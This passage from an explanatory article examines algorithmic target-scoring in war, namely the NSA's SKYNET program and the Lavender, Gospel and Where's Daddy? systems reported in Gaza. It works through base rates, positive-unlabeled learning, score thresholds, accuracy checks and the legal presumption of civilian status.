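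Zaidan "absolutely" denied to The Intercept that he belonged to either group. The slide included no evidence for the labels, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would not explain them. The slide also showed a watch-list number, which suggests that the government had a file on Zaidan before SKYNET scored his phone, so his membership label probably didn't come from the program. The Muslim Brotherhood label may have had some basis. Much later, when Zaidan was media adviser to Syria's transitional president, the news outlet Jordan Daily described him as a former Brotherhood figure. But past membership of the Brotherhood would not make him a member of al-Qaeda or a courier.

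Zaidan had spent his career covering al-Qaeda and the Taliban and had interviewed bin Laden several times. A reporter covering these groups travels between the cities where militants and their acquaintances live, stays overnight, and phones people on arrival. A careful reporter may also switch phones off or change them to protect sources. Zaidan received messages from al-Qaeda's leader, as a courier would. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 someone left another tape at his office gate. Unlike a courier, Zaidan broadcast what he was given, but call records don't show that.

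In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan pointed out that millions of people live in Lahore and Faisalabad and described journalists as "some sort of go-between" for parties that don't talk to each other. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, said any reporter who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect by the standard applied to Zaidan. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) likewise saw only a journalist's normal contact with sources in the reported evidence.

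If Zaidan's denial is true, SKYNET's description of his behavior was correct, but the inference from behavior to membership was wrong. Data from more phones and better features might not fix this, because a reporter and a courier may move and call in the same way. The same result could be a success for an agency hunting for bin Laden, which would want to know which phones might lead to him. Bin Laden worried about this too. In a letter of May 2010 he warned that the Americans might be monitoring journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera," without the journalists' knowledge.

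### Leads or targets

Nobody has shown that a SKYNET score led to a strike. The slides describe an experiment with "preliminary" results, and the researchers wrote that much remained to be done. In the second set of slides, a "human in the loop" evaluates the travel reports and decides which matter most. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that such an algorithm was more likely to advise analysts than to decide for them, though he added "or at least I would hope so." Popular Science cautioned that outsiders don't know whether the NSA later refined the program or abandoned it. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about how it used the results.

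A precision of 10 percent would be excellent for finding leads. An agency that narrows 55 million phones to 4,900, of which 500 belong to couriers, has made its search thousands of times easier. It can then listen to calls, check travel against other records and drop most of the names. The people it drops have been harmed by the loss of privacy, but they are still alive. If the agency instead fired missiles at everyone on the list, it would attack about 4,400 people by mistake.

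A more likely use falls between those two, with the score as one item in a file. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, metadata analysis was probably one of several sources for human analysts and commanders, so its uncertainty entered the process at many points. The law of war doesn't treat a program's output as inherently different from an informant's tip, since both can be wrong, and what matters is how much weight a commander gives it. The article adds that evidence of belonging to a suspect network does not by itself establish that someone is a lawful target. In doubtful cases, the Pentagon's manual at the time rejected any legal presumption that a person was a civilian and required only a good-faith decision based on the available information.

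An analyst can also count the same evidence twice, for instance by treating "courier-like travel" in a file as new support for a suspicion that arose from the same travel. There is no public evidence that this happened with SKYNET, but a human reviewer would have to know where each item in the file came from to prevent it.

### A phone in place of its owner

On the slide, the researchers put "PROB" before Zaidan's name, apparently short for "probably." Call records describe a phone, and someone still has to work out whose it is. Even if the name is right, the owner may have left the phone with someone else, such as his brother. A force that strikes a phone's location is therefore using the phone as a proxy for a person, whatever evidence put that person on its list.

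If analysts named the right owner nine times in ten, and the owner was carrying the phone nine times in ten, a strike on the phone would reach the right person about 81 percent of the time, because the two probabilities multiply. This error does not depend on the base rate, and it affects personality strikes as much as signature strikes.

An anonymous former drone operator for the military's Joint Special Operations Command told The Intercept (2014) how the military located targets by their phones. A device on the drone imitated a cell tower and forced the target's phone to connect, which let the military track it to within 30 feet. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones," the operator said. Some targets, unaware of the tracking, lent their phones to friends, wives or children, and others swapped SIM cards on purpose. The operator was certain that the method had killed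 innocent people, but just as certain that it had removed terrorists and networks that planted bombs against American troops.

Operators needed at least two sources of intelligence before a strike. In Yemen, according to the same operator, these were usually the phone signal and the drone's video. The video can confirm that a man is where the phone is, but it adds little about his identity unless the analysts know what the target looks like. A National Security Council spokeswoman would not discuss such details, but said the government's assessments "are not based on a single piece of information."

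The Drone Papers, a series The Intercept published in 2015 from leaked military slides, added documents to these accounts. One slide showed how a watch list appeared on operators' screens, with the codes of SIM cards and handsets linked to named individuals. The anonymous source of the slides said analysts attributed phones to the wrong people strikingly often, and could take months or years to realize that the "really hot target" they had been following was "his mother's phone the whole time." The Pentagon, the White House and Special Operations Command declined to comment. According to The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary*, operators used "touchdown" to mean that a strike or raid had neutralized the phone, and "jackpot" to mean that a strike had killed the intended person.

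The Intercept's *Firing Blind* describes a leaked Pentagon study, which found that intercepted signals made up more than half of the intelligence on targets in Yemen and Somalia and rated them inferior to interrogations and captured documents. Signals were also scarce there. Analysts received 160 reports of cell data a month in Somalia and 50 in Yemen, compared with 8,900 in Afghanistan. After finding a phone, analysts checked drone video for distinguishing physical features, but only some of the Reaper drones had high-definition cameras. Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, told The Intercept that other sources had to confirm a person's presence "because what you really intercepted was the phone."

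In *Eyes Wide Shut*, the former military lawyers Chris Jenks and Geoffrey Corn argue that the criticism is overblown. They point out that armies have long fired on enemies they know only from signals, for example with missiles that home in on radar emissions. They argue that preparing a drone strike took months and that the law requires reasonable care, not perfection. If a militant lends out his phone to avoid attack and the borrower is killed, they blame the militant. They also attack The Intercept's evidence, especially that from its other operator, Brandon Bryant, a junior airman who admitted he didn't know whether his unit worked with the NSA. The radar comparison is weaker than it looks, because an air-defense radar is a military object whoever is operating it, while a phone is a target only because of the person thought to be holding it.

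In Just Security's *Military Targeting Based on Cellphone Location*, the law professors Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks reply that the enemy's misconduct doesn't release an attacker from the duty to take precautions, so forces that know militants lend their phones have to take that into account. They compare a phone to a car or a house, which also indicates where a person is until he lends it or leaves it, so the evidence weakens with time. One of their remedies is more surveillance, such as listening to a call before firing to check who is on the line. They also fault The Intercept for ignoring that the civilian casualty rate from drone strikes in Pakistan fell as phone tracking increased. Other changes could explain the fall, but it fits poorly with a claim that phone tracking was making strikes deadlier for civilians.

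Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, made the best-known statement on the subject in April 2014, while debating the law professor David Cole at Johns Hopkins University (Jeffery 2014, *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security*). Cole quoted a former NSA lawyer's claim that metadata "absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life" (Just Security, *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*). Hayden agreed and said, "We kill people based on metadata." He immediately added that the government did not do this with the metadata under debate, by which he apparently meant Americans' phone records, according to ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014).

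Hayden's remark is good evidence that metadata contributed to decisions to kill, but it doesn't show that metadata was ever the only basis for one. It is also weak evidence about SKYNET, because Hayden left the CIA three years before the researchers presented their slides. He has also written that the intelligence for signature strikes "always had multiple threads and deep history" and was nearly encyclopedic. In PBS's *The privacy vs security battle reignited*, an interviewer read those words back to him. Hayden replied "Right" when the interviewer then mentioned another story from the same chapter, in which the Americans got the wrong one-legged man.

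## How are Israel's target-scoring systems reported to work?

Israeli intelligence officers have told reporters that scores led to many strikes in Gaza, whereas SKYNET's scores may never have led to one. They describe three programs: Lavender rates people, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets, and Where's Daddy? alerts an officer when a marked person comes home. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirm that Lavender and the Gospel exist but deny that either selects targets.

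Most of the detail comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Hebrew outlet Local Call and its partner +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked first-hand with AI-generated targets. Two other sources date from before the war: a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, and a talk by the head of that unit's AI center.

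### A score for almost every resident

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gives nearly all of them a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone rated above it becomes a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 names.

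The sources trace the army's need for such a list to a change of policy. In earlier wars, they said, senior commanders were the only people the army bombed in their homes. Officers built each case by hand, cross-checking the evidence that the man was a senior member, finding his address and establishing when he was there. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing this way, whatever his rank. The number of targets rose from a few dozen to tens of thousands, and the army did not know who most of the new ones were. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," said a senior officer whom Abraham calls B.

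Three people familiar with the systems gave The Washington Post a similar account, according to The Jerusalem Post. They said the military had developed Lavender in 2020, before the war, and that it scored people on their likelihood of membership. Abraham's sources say officers used it only as an aid until about two weeks into the war, when the army allowed them to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

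### Learning from a list of known members

Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports on a February 2023 talk at a Tel Aviv University conference by the head of Unit 8200's AI center, identified only as Col. Yoav. He described "a system that knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. It did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. The unit had used the system to identify commanders of Hamas missile units during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and the unit's AI tools had produced 200 new targets during that operation.

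Human Rights Watch says the method was positive-unlabeled learning, and believes the tool was either Lavender or another one built on the same technology. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both members and non-members. An intelligence service has a list of people it believes are members, but nearly everyone else is "unlabeled," a mixture of civilians and undiscovered members. Medical records have the same gap. They list the diseases a patient has been diagnosed with, but, as *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) points out, a missing diagnosis doesn't mean the patient is healthy.

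One common version of the method goes like this:

1. Analysts compile a list of known members, with surveillance records for each.
2. The program searches everyone else's records for the people least like anyone on the list, and provisionally treats them as civilians.
3. It trains an ordinary classifier to tell the listed members from these provisional civilians.
4. It scores the whole population with that classifier, so that people who resemble the listed members score high.

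Nobody has disclosed which version Unit 8200 used. Col. Yoav's slides, which Abraham obtained, show the same general sequence: the machine receives data on existing operatives, learns their features and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to those operatives. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he told the audience, adding that humans make the decisions.

A simpler version skips the search for civilians and trains the program to predict who is on the list. A correction then turns that prediction into a chance of membership. If the listed members are a random sample of all members, then

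chance of being on the list = share of members who are listed × chance of being a member.

Suppose that 10 percent of the people with a certain calling pattern are on the list. If analysts have listed a quarter of all members, 40 percent of the people with that pattern are members. If they have listed half, 20 percent are. Analysts can't tell from the data alone which is right, because a short list may mean that the group is small or that they have found few of its members. The program can still rank people correctly, with the most likely members at the top, but a score of 80 need not mean an 80 percent chance that someone is a member.

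Even the ranking may be wrong if the list isn't a random sample, and Israel's is very unlikely to have been one. If the army had not routinely tracked junior fighters, its list presumably leaned toward commanders and men whose phones it was already tapping. A program trained on them would pick out similar people, much as SKYNET picked out people who resembled the seven couriers the NSA already knew. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) notes that most work on the method assumes random labels and roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives. By the IDF's own account, Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, which is at most a few percent of Gaza's population.

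Such a program's performance is also hard to measure. Analysts can estimate the miss rate by hiding some listed members from the program and counting how many it fails to flag, as the NSA did with its couriers. They can't measure precision the same way, Bekker and Davis explain, because nobody knows which of the flagged people who weren't already listed are civilians. Analysts need either a good outside estimate of how many members exist or a manual check of the names. Abraham's sources say the army manually checked several hundred names and estimated that about one in ten was an error.

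Human Rights Watch concludes that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" and is inadequate for identifying lawful targets. This is too harsh as a judgment of the mathematics, since the method can rank people well when its assumptions hold. It is a much stronger objection to treating a high score as enough reason to attack someone.

### What a loose label teaches the program

The method also assumes that everyone on the list belongs there, which *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) calls the "No False Positive" assumption. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defense workers, who fight fires and dig people out of rubble.

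In a hypothetical territory of a million people, 2,000 are rescue workers, and 100 of them are wrongly included in a training list of 1,000 supposed militants. After an explosion, all the rescue workers, and nobody else, phone a dispatcher and drive toward the blast. That pattern appears in 10 percent of the list but only 0.2 percent of the population, so it is 50 times as common on the list. The program will treat it as strong evidence of membership and raise the scores of the other 1,900 rescue workers.

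The program has calculated correctly, because the people on its list do share that habit. More surveillance would only increase the confidence of its scores. The usual test would not expose the problem either. If analysts withhold some of the listed names from the program and it gives a high score to a withheld rescue worker, the test counts that as a success.

Abraham's source made the same point about Lavender. He argued that even someone who thinks civil defense workers deserve to die should worry about training the program on their communications, because it would then pick out "many people with a civilian communication profile." These might include ambulance drivers and municipal repair crews.

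Whether the label was a mistake depends on what the army meant by an operative. Civil defense crews in Gaza work for a government that Hamas runs, and an officer who wanted to target everyone on its payroll would have labeled them correctly. In that case the target category itself would be too broad, since a firefighter has no combat function under the ICRC's definition. Another of Abraham's sources asked whether unpaid helpers and former members of Hamas count as operatives. Whoever compiles the training list answers these questions, perhaps without noticing. Human Rights Watch adds that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organizations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. If the army used similarly broad definitions in training, the scores would reflect them.

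The claim about the training data rests on one anonymous person, and the IDF has not published the data. Abraham's sources also say that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defense workers because they communicated like militants. This fits the claim but doesn't prove it, because police officers in a territory under Hamas rule would talk to Hamas members often enough to score high even if every training label were correct.

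### Features of a militant, or of a family in wartime

No outsider has seen the list of features Lavender uses. The closest public description is in *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." Abraham's sources identified its author as the commander of Unit 8200, whom Human Rights Watch names as Yossi Sariel. Sariel proposes a "target machine" that weighs "hundreds and thousands" of features. Humans choose the features at first, and the machine later identifies them automatically. His examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. The Washington Post's sources gave much the same examples for Lavender and added being named in Hamas files. The similarity suggests Sariel was describing something close to the real tool, although the Post's sources could have taken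 their examples from the book, which was already public.

Militants do these things to avoid detection, but other people do them for ordinary reasons. A WhatsApp group may include an extended family, the residents of an apartment block or the parents of a school class, and one militant member gives everyone else in the group the feature. People replace phones that break or get lost, and lend them to relatives who have none. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one of Abraham's sources said.

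On October 13, 2023, the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Families who obeyed changed address, which is one of the signs in Sariel's book. When a whole population moves, moving doesn't help identify militants. A program retrained on wartime data would learn to ignore it, but one trained only on peacetime data would raise the scores of displaced people in general. Retraining was feasible, since Col. Yoav said his unit had updated its system about 150 times during the 2021 operation. None of the sources explains how the unit dealt with displacement in 2023.

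Lavender also reportedly made errors unrelated to behavior, sometimes flagging people who shared a name and nickname with an operative or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. B. said most of its mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man."

### Choosing buildings

According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, the air force ran out of targets in past conflicts, so the army set up a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build a "bank" of targets in advance. The directorate combines drone footage, intercepted calls and records of people's movements, and reportedly uses the Gospel to turn them into targets much faster than analysts could. An earlier +972 report, cited by The Conversation, said that the Gospel produced targets "almost automatically" and quoted a former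 intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory."

The military's own description is milder. The IDF (2024) says that the Gospel, which it first used operationally in 2021, combines data from separate databases and suggests physical objects that may have a military affiliation. An analyst then examines the basis for the suggestion. In both accounts, software proposes buildings, but they differ on how much work remains for the analyst.

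Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses positive-unlabeled learning too, but has less information about it than about Lavender. Based on media reports, it says the Gospel's targets include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets." Current and former intelligence analysts told reporters that power targets were civilian structures that the army attacked to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. If so, more accurate software would not have spared these buildings, because the program's users wanted it to find them.

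A family home, unlike a tunnel, is on the list because of who lives there. The presence of a sleeping fighter does not by itself make a house a military objective. The lawful target, if there is one, is the man, and the attacker has to weigh the harm to his family and neighbors. A mistake about him can therefore put the wrong house on the list. The Washington Post's sources described a direct link of this kind, saying that estimates from Lavender and other programs fed into the Gospel, which analysts could query. Abraham treats the Gospel and Lavender as separate systems, and units may have used the names differently.

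### An alert when the target comes home

Where's Daddy? was one of several programs that followed people already marked as targets. According to Abraham's sources, these programs tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his house. The officer then marked the house for bombing, often at night with the family inside. One source described entering hundreds of targets at a time and then waiting "to see who you can kill."

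The sources said the army struck men at home because surveillance could automatically link almost everyone in Gaza to a house, while finding a man at a military position took more work. An officer Abraham calls A. said the army bombed homes "without hesitation, as a first option." The army used the home as a proxy for the man's location, and it was also where he was most likely to be among civilians.

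In the first two weeks, officers reportedly entered several thousand names into these programs, including members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on October 7. One source said the list later grew to include everyone Lavender had marked, a much broader group. Another recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

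These accounts don't fully agree on timing. The same source dated the expansion to a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza, but an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it to save munitions. The six officers may have worked in different units and seen different parts of the campaign. Their testimony is better evidence of what the tools did than of how long the whole army relied on them.

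An alert can also be out of date by the time of the strike. Abraham reports that on several occasions a bomb hit a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not verified his location in real time. Human Rights Watch considers phone data too inaccurate for such strikes, especially where bombing has damaged the network and people can't charge their phones.

### The Israeli military's reply

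In April 2024 the IDF told The Guardian that some of the allegations against it were "baseless in fact" (*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024). It said it had no AI system for identifying terrorists or predicting who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources," and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also rejected outright any claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

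The IDF gave a fuller account that June and last updated it in October 2026. Under its rules, a trained analyst must identify every target, examine the evidence independently and confirm that the person or object meets the legal definition. An authorized intelligence officer must approve the finding. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. Neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for a target. The IDF says analysts verify and regularly update the data in Lavender, and that the tools reduce errors by giving analysts more of the relevant intelligence. It told The Washington Post that, "if anything, these tools have minimized collateral damage," according to The Jerusalem Post.

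The reply is partly convincing, because an analyst who can see several sources side by side can more easily notice that a phone has changed hands or that two men share a name. But most of the reply describes rules, and Abraham's officers describe what was done in practice. They say that for junior militants the only check was whether the target was a man. Officers could have ignored the rules, or a wartime order could have overridden them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

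The IDF's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with Col. Yoav's talk. The scoring program may be separate from the database called Lavender, or the IDF may not regard a score as a prediction. A database that isn't a list of confirmed operatives could still list probable ones. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

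Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but did not confirm any other technical details about it. It had no access to Lavender and could not document when or where the military used any of the tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. It found what looked like operational data, apparently posted by mistake, in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The files divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population estimates consistent with a ten-year-old census. They seem to be for monitoring evacuations, not scoring people.

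### Newer testimony and newer wars

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's acronym for the civilians it expects a strike to kill. According to the Chinese journalist 徐 (2026), in *被指控“叛国”的以色列导演，拍到了什么？*, its 24 interviewees come from the Israeli military and intelligence services. They describe a program that analyzes the calling patterns of known Hamas members and searches tens of thousands of monitored phones for similar patterns. This matches Abraham's earlier report, but he gathered both sets of testimony, and because the film disguises faces and voices, outsiders can't tell how many of its witnesses are new.

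The military denied the film's content. Eichner (2026), in *‘It hurts because it comes from within’*, reports that a government spokesman called the film a "targeted attack" on Israel and that agencies were preparing rebuttals before they had obtained a copy. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues that the film presents a system for limiting casualties as deliberate mass killing, and questions whether its witnesses knew first-hand about the decisions they describe.

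Israel has also used AI to find targets outside Gaza, though there are no public reports of Lavender being used there. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, officials described a new classified platform that searches hacked cameras, payment systems and internet traffic for clues to leaders' movements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). Its task is more like that of Where's Daddy? than Lavender's, because Israel already knew whom it wanted to kill and needed to find them.

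The evidence for scoring is thinner in Lebanon. Bulos, in *Inside Israel's AI targeting system*, describes the case of Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of his village, whom Israel killed with two missiles in February 2026. An anonymous AI specialist described how software could have combined Turmus's phone data, movements and relationships into a threat profile. But Bulos acknowledges that nobody knows what put him on the list, and Israel hardly needed an algorithm to find him, since he used to tell his family, "The Israelis already know me." His family described him as a former fighter who had moved into administration, while Israel said he was working on military and financial matters to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure.

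When full-scale fighting with Hezbollah resumed in March, Israel had trouble identifying the group's new leaders because it had killed many of the old ones and had not had time to rebuild its intelligence database, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *‘Iran Data’ Guides Israel to Hezbollah Leaders in Lebanon*. Assassinations declined at first. The newspaper's sources said data gathered outside Lebanon gave Israel the most decisive help in finding targets.

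## What changes when the threshold is moved?

Lavender reportedly rates nearly everyone in Gaza, so the number of people it puts forward depends on the minimum rating an officer accepts. Human Rights Watch concludes from press reports that Israeli officers set this threshold. Nobody has published its value or said how senior an officer had to be to change it. B., the senior officer who spoke to Abraham, said that on days when too few people had a sufficient rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold."

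The list therefore had 37,000 names at its longest. B. said the total kept changing depending on "where you set the bar" for counting someone as a Hamas operative. The IDF denies that any such kill list existed.

B.'s remark covers two different changes. Officers can lower the threshold by accepting weaker evidence that someone is an operative, or they can widen the definition of an operative. B. was apparently describing a wider definition when he said that the machine sometimes brought in police officers and civil defense workers, "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs." Both changes lengthen the list. People checking its accuracy should find more errors with a lower threshold, but they may find fewer with a wider definition, because a policeman who used to count as a mistake now counts as a correct identification.

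### What the accuracy check covered

About two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources say, intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and checked them by hand. They judged 90 percent of the selections correct, and the army then authorized sweeping use of the lists. One officer said that mistakes "were treated statistically." Another defended the practice, saying that verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but that he would accept the margin of error for a junior militant.

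The sample was big enough to be informative. If the checkers judged 270 of 300 names correct, sampling error alone would put the true share between about 86 and 93 percent. Their standard for counting a name as correct is a bigger problem.

According to Abraham, the check measured whether Lavender had correctly identified a person's "affiliation with Hamas." Elsewhere his report describes the other 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing. These are different tests, since Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, and a municipal clerk might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. If 30 of the 270 names counted as correct belonged to clerks and traffic police, 90 percent of the sample would still be affiliated with Hamas, but only 80 percent would be in its military wing, and the error rate would be 20 percent instead of the reported 10 percent.

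The sources don't say what evidence the checkers used. If they consulted the same intercepted calls and databases that Lavender used, they may have repeated its mistakes. They also sampled only people Lavender had selected, so they learned nothing about how many fighters it missed. And checking names can't reveal errors in matching a name to a house, such as those caused by borrowed phones, which B. blamed for most of the mistakes.

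The result also held for only one threshold at one time. When officers lowered the threshold, they were using a list they had not tested. RUSI found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use, even though the war was changing how everyone in Gaza moved and used their phones. It is unsafe to apply the 10 percent error rate to the longest list, of 37,000 people, and conclude that 3,700 were marked by mistake, because that list presumably came from a low threshold and none of the sources says that the army sampled it.

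### The people just above the line

A hypothetical example shows how much the results depend on the threshold. Suppose a territory has 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and software gives each man a score. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 3 for fighters and 0 for everyone else. This would be very good software, since a randomly chosen fighter would outscore a randomly chosen non-fighter 98 percent of the time.

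| Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision of the whole list | Precision among those just added | Chance that a man exactly at the cut-off is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15,000 | 630 | 96% | – | 85% |
| 2.5 | 20,740 | 2,920 | 88% | 72% | 56% |
| 2 | 25,240 | 10,690 | 70% | 37% | 22% |

Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2.5 adds about 8,000 men, of whom 2,300 are not fighters. Lowering it again to 2 adds another 12,300, of whom 7,800, or nearly two in three, are not fighters. An official could still truthfully call the whole list 70 percent accurate, because the men with higher scores are more likely to be fighters.

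Errors increase this quickly because there are almost 16 non-fighters for every fighter. At a cut-off of 3, the only non-fighters the software flags are those in the thin upper tail of their bell curve. Each step down adds more non-fighters than the one before, while fewer and fewer fighters remain to be found.

At a cut-off of 2.6, 90 percent of the men on the list in this example are fighters, which matches the accuracy reported for Lavender. But a man who scores exactly 2.6 has only a 63 percent chance of being a fighter. A random sample of the whole list would barely reveal this, since only about 23 men in a sample of 300 would score between 2.6 and 2.7. To measure the error rate near the cut-off, checkers would have to deliberately sample men who score in that range.

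Whenever a higher score means stronger evidence, the people added last as the threshold drops are the weakest cases on the list, so an average error rate understates the risk of error for them. This holds even though real scores don't follow such tidy curves and nobody outside the army knows what Lavender's look like.

### What a threshold implies about costs

There is a standard way to choose a threshold deliberately, which is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a man is a fighter, *c* the harm of striking a civilian and *b* the loss from sparing a fighter. Striking him carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and sparing him carries an expected cost of *p* × *b*. Striking is the cheaper choice when

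*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter (*c* = 9*b*), the threshold is 90 percent. We can also work backward from a threshold to the relative weight it gives the two mistakes. In the example, a man who scores exactly 2, the cut-off, has a 22 percent chance of being a fighter, so whoever chose that cut-off acted as if sparing a fighter were three and a half times as bad as killing a civilian. They may never have thought so, and may just have wanted a longer list of targets.

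The formula applies to each man, not to the list as a whole. "Ninety percent accurate" can mean that the force is at least 90 percent sure of every man it flags, or that its list is 90 percent right on average. In the example, the first policy needs a cut-off of about 3.15. It would flag 13,600 men, and the list would be 97 percent right on average. The second policy would add about 8,300 men, of whom 1,800 are not fighters.

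Both harms are hard to estimate. Sparing a fighter does less harm if the force can capture him, or attack him later when the evidence is better. It also does less harm if killing him and his family would produce new fighters, and B. himself expected Gaza's bereaved families to make recruiting much easier for Hamas.

The formula also leaves out the option of checking again before deciding. If another check would settle the matter, it is worth making whenever its burden is smaller than the expected harm of the mistake it could prevent, which for a man at 90 percent is a tenth of *c*. The officer who defended the margin of error told Abraham that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target," but The Washington Post reports that the army's target factory had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. Three hundred people could spend an hour on each of 37,000 names in a little over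 fifteen eight-hour shifts each. They had other work, and an hour would not always have been enough, but it is not obvious that they lacked the time.

The army reportedly reduced its checks instead. Before the war, according to The Post, soldiers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. At the start of the war, the army lowered this to one, and in some cases soldiers attacked with none. "In the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half," said one person, who found that acceptable in wartime but added that "then they sometimes cut all the work."

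Dropping a check lowers the standard of evidence even if the cut-off stays the same. Without a report from a human source, the man who scores 2 in the example has a 22 percent chance of being a fighter. A report would raise that to 84 percent if such reports are 18 times as common for fighters as for other men.

The standard also seems to have differed between units. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes officers who confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

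### How much doubt the law allows

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I establishes the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. If the smallest doubt were enough, the rule would forbid almost every attack on someone out of uniform, since intelligence is never certain. Lawyers therefore argue about how much doubt it takes. The ICRC's guidance on direct participation in hostilities calls for the level of certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, which is less than a criminal court would demand. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops.

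The text of Article 50 gives no weight to *b*, the loss from sparing a fighter, but Britain's addition gives it some. Under the formula, a valuable enough target would justify an attack on very weak evidence, such as evidence that gives only a 10 percent chance that the man is a bomb-maker. A presumption of civilian status is meant to prevent a target's value from making up for weak evidence.

The United States adopted a presumption of this kind only in July 2023, when the Department of Defense revised its law of war manual, which had previously rejected one. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brought the American position much closer to the protocol's, but the manual gives no percentage, and much still depends on how strongly the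 information must indicate a military objective.

Human Rights Watch objects that a scoring system creates its own presumptions about who is a target, whereas the law presumes that people are civilians. Scores don't have to do this. In the example, the calculation starts from a 6 percent chance that any given man is a fighter, and a score must be strong evidence to overcome that. Officers reverse the presumption when they treat a name on the list as settled. Abraham's sources say this happened, because the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's decision as an order.

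Whether a known error rate can ever satisfy the law is a harder question. One of the officers said the army reasoned that even if you aren't sure the machine is right about a person, "you know that statistically it's fine." This reasoning has some merit. Every source of intelligence is sometimes wrong, and commanders seldom know how often an informant is wrong. A commander who knows that his source is wrong one time in ten is better informed than one who has never measured the error rate. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

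In each attack, the attacker has to do everything feasible to verify the particular target. An average for the whole list is the right estimate for a man only if the commander knows nothing else about him. The army knew at least each man's rating, and it usually had recordings or a file that an analyst could open. The law can treat two men differently even if both are 90 percent likely to be fighters. If ten minutes of listening to one man's calls would remove the doubt, the attacker has to listen. If no feasible check would help with the other, the attacker may be entitled to act on a reasonable belief. A statistical error rate can support that belief, but it can't replace a feasible check.

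### When commanders want more targets

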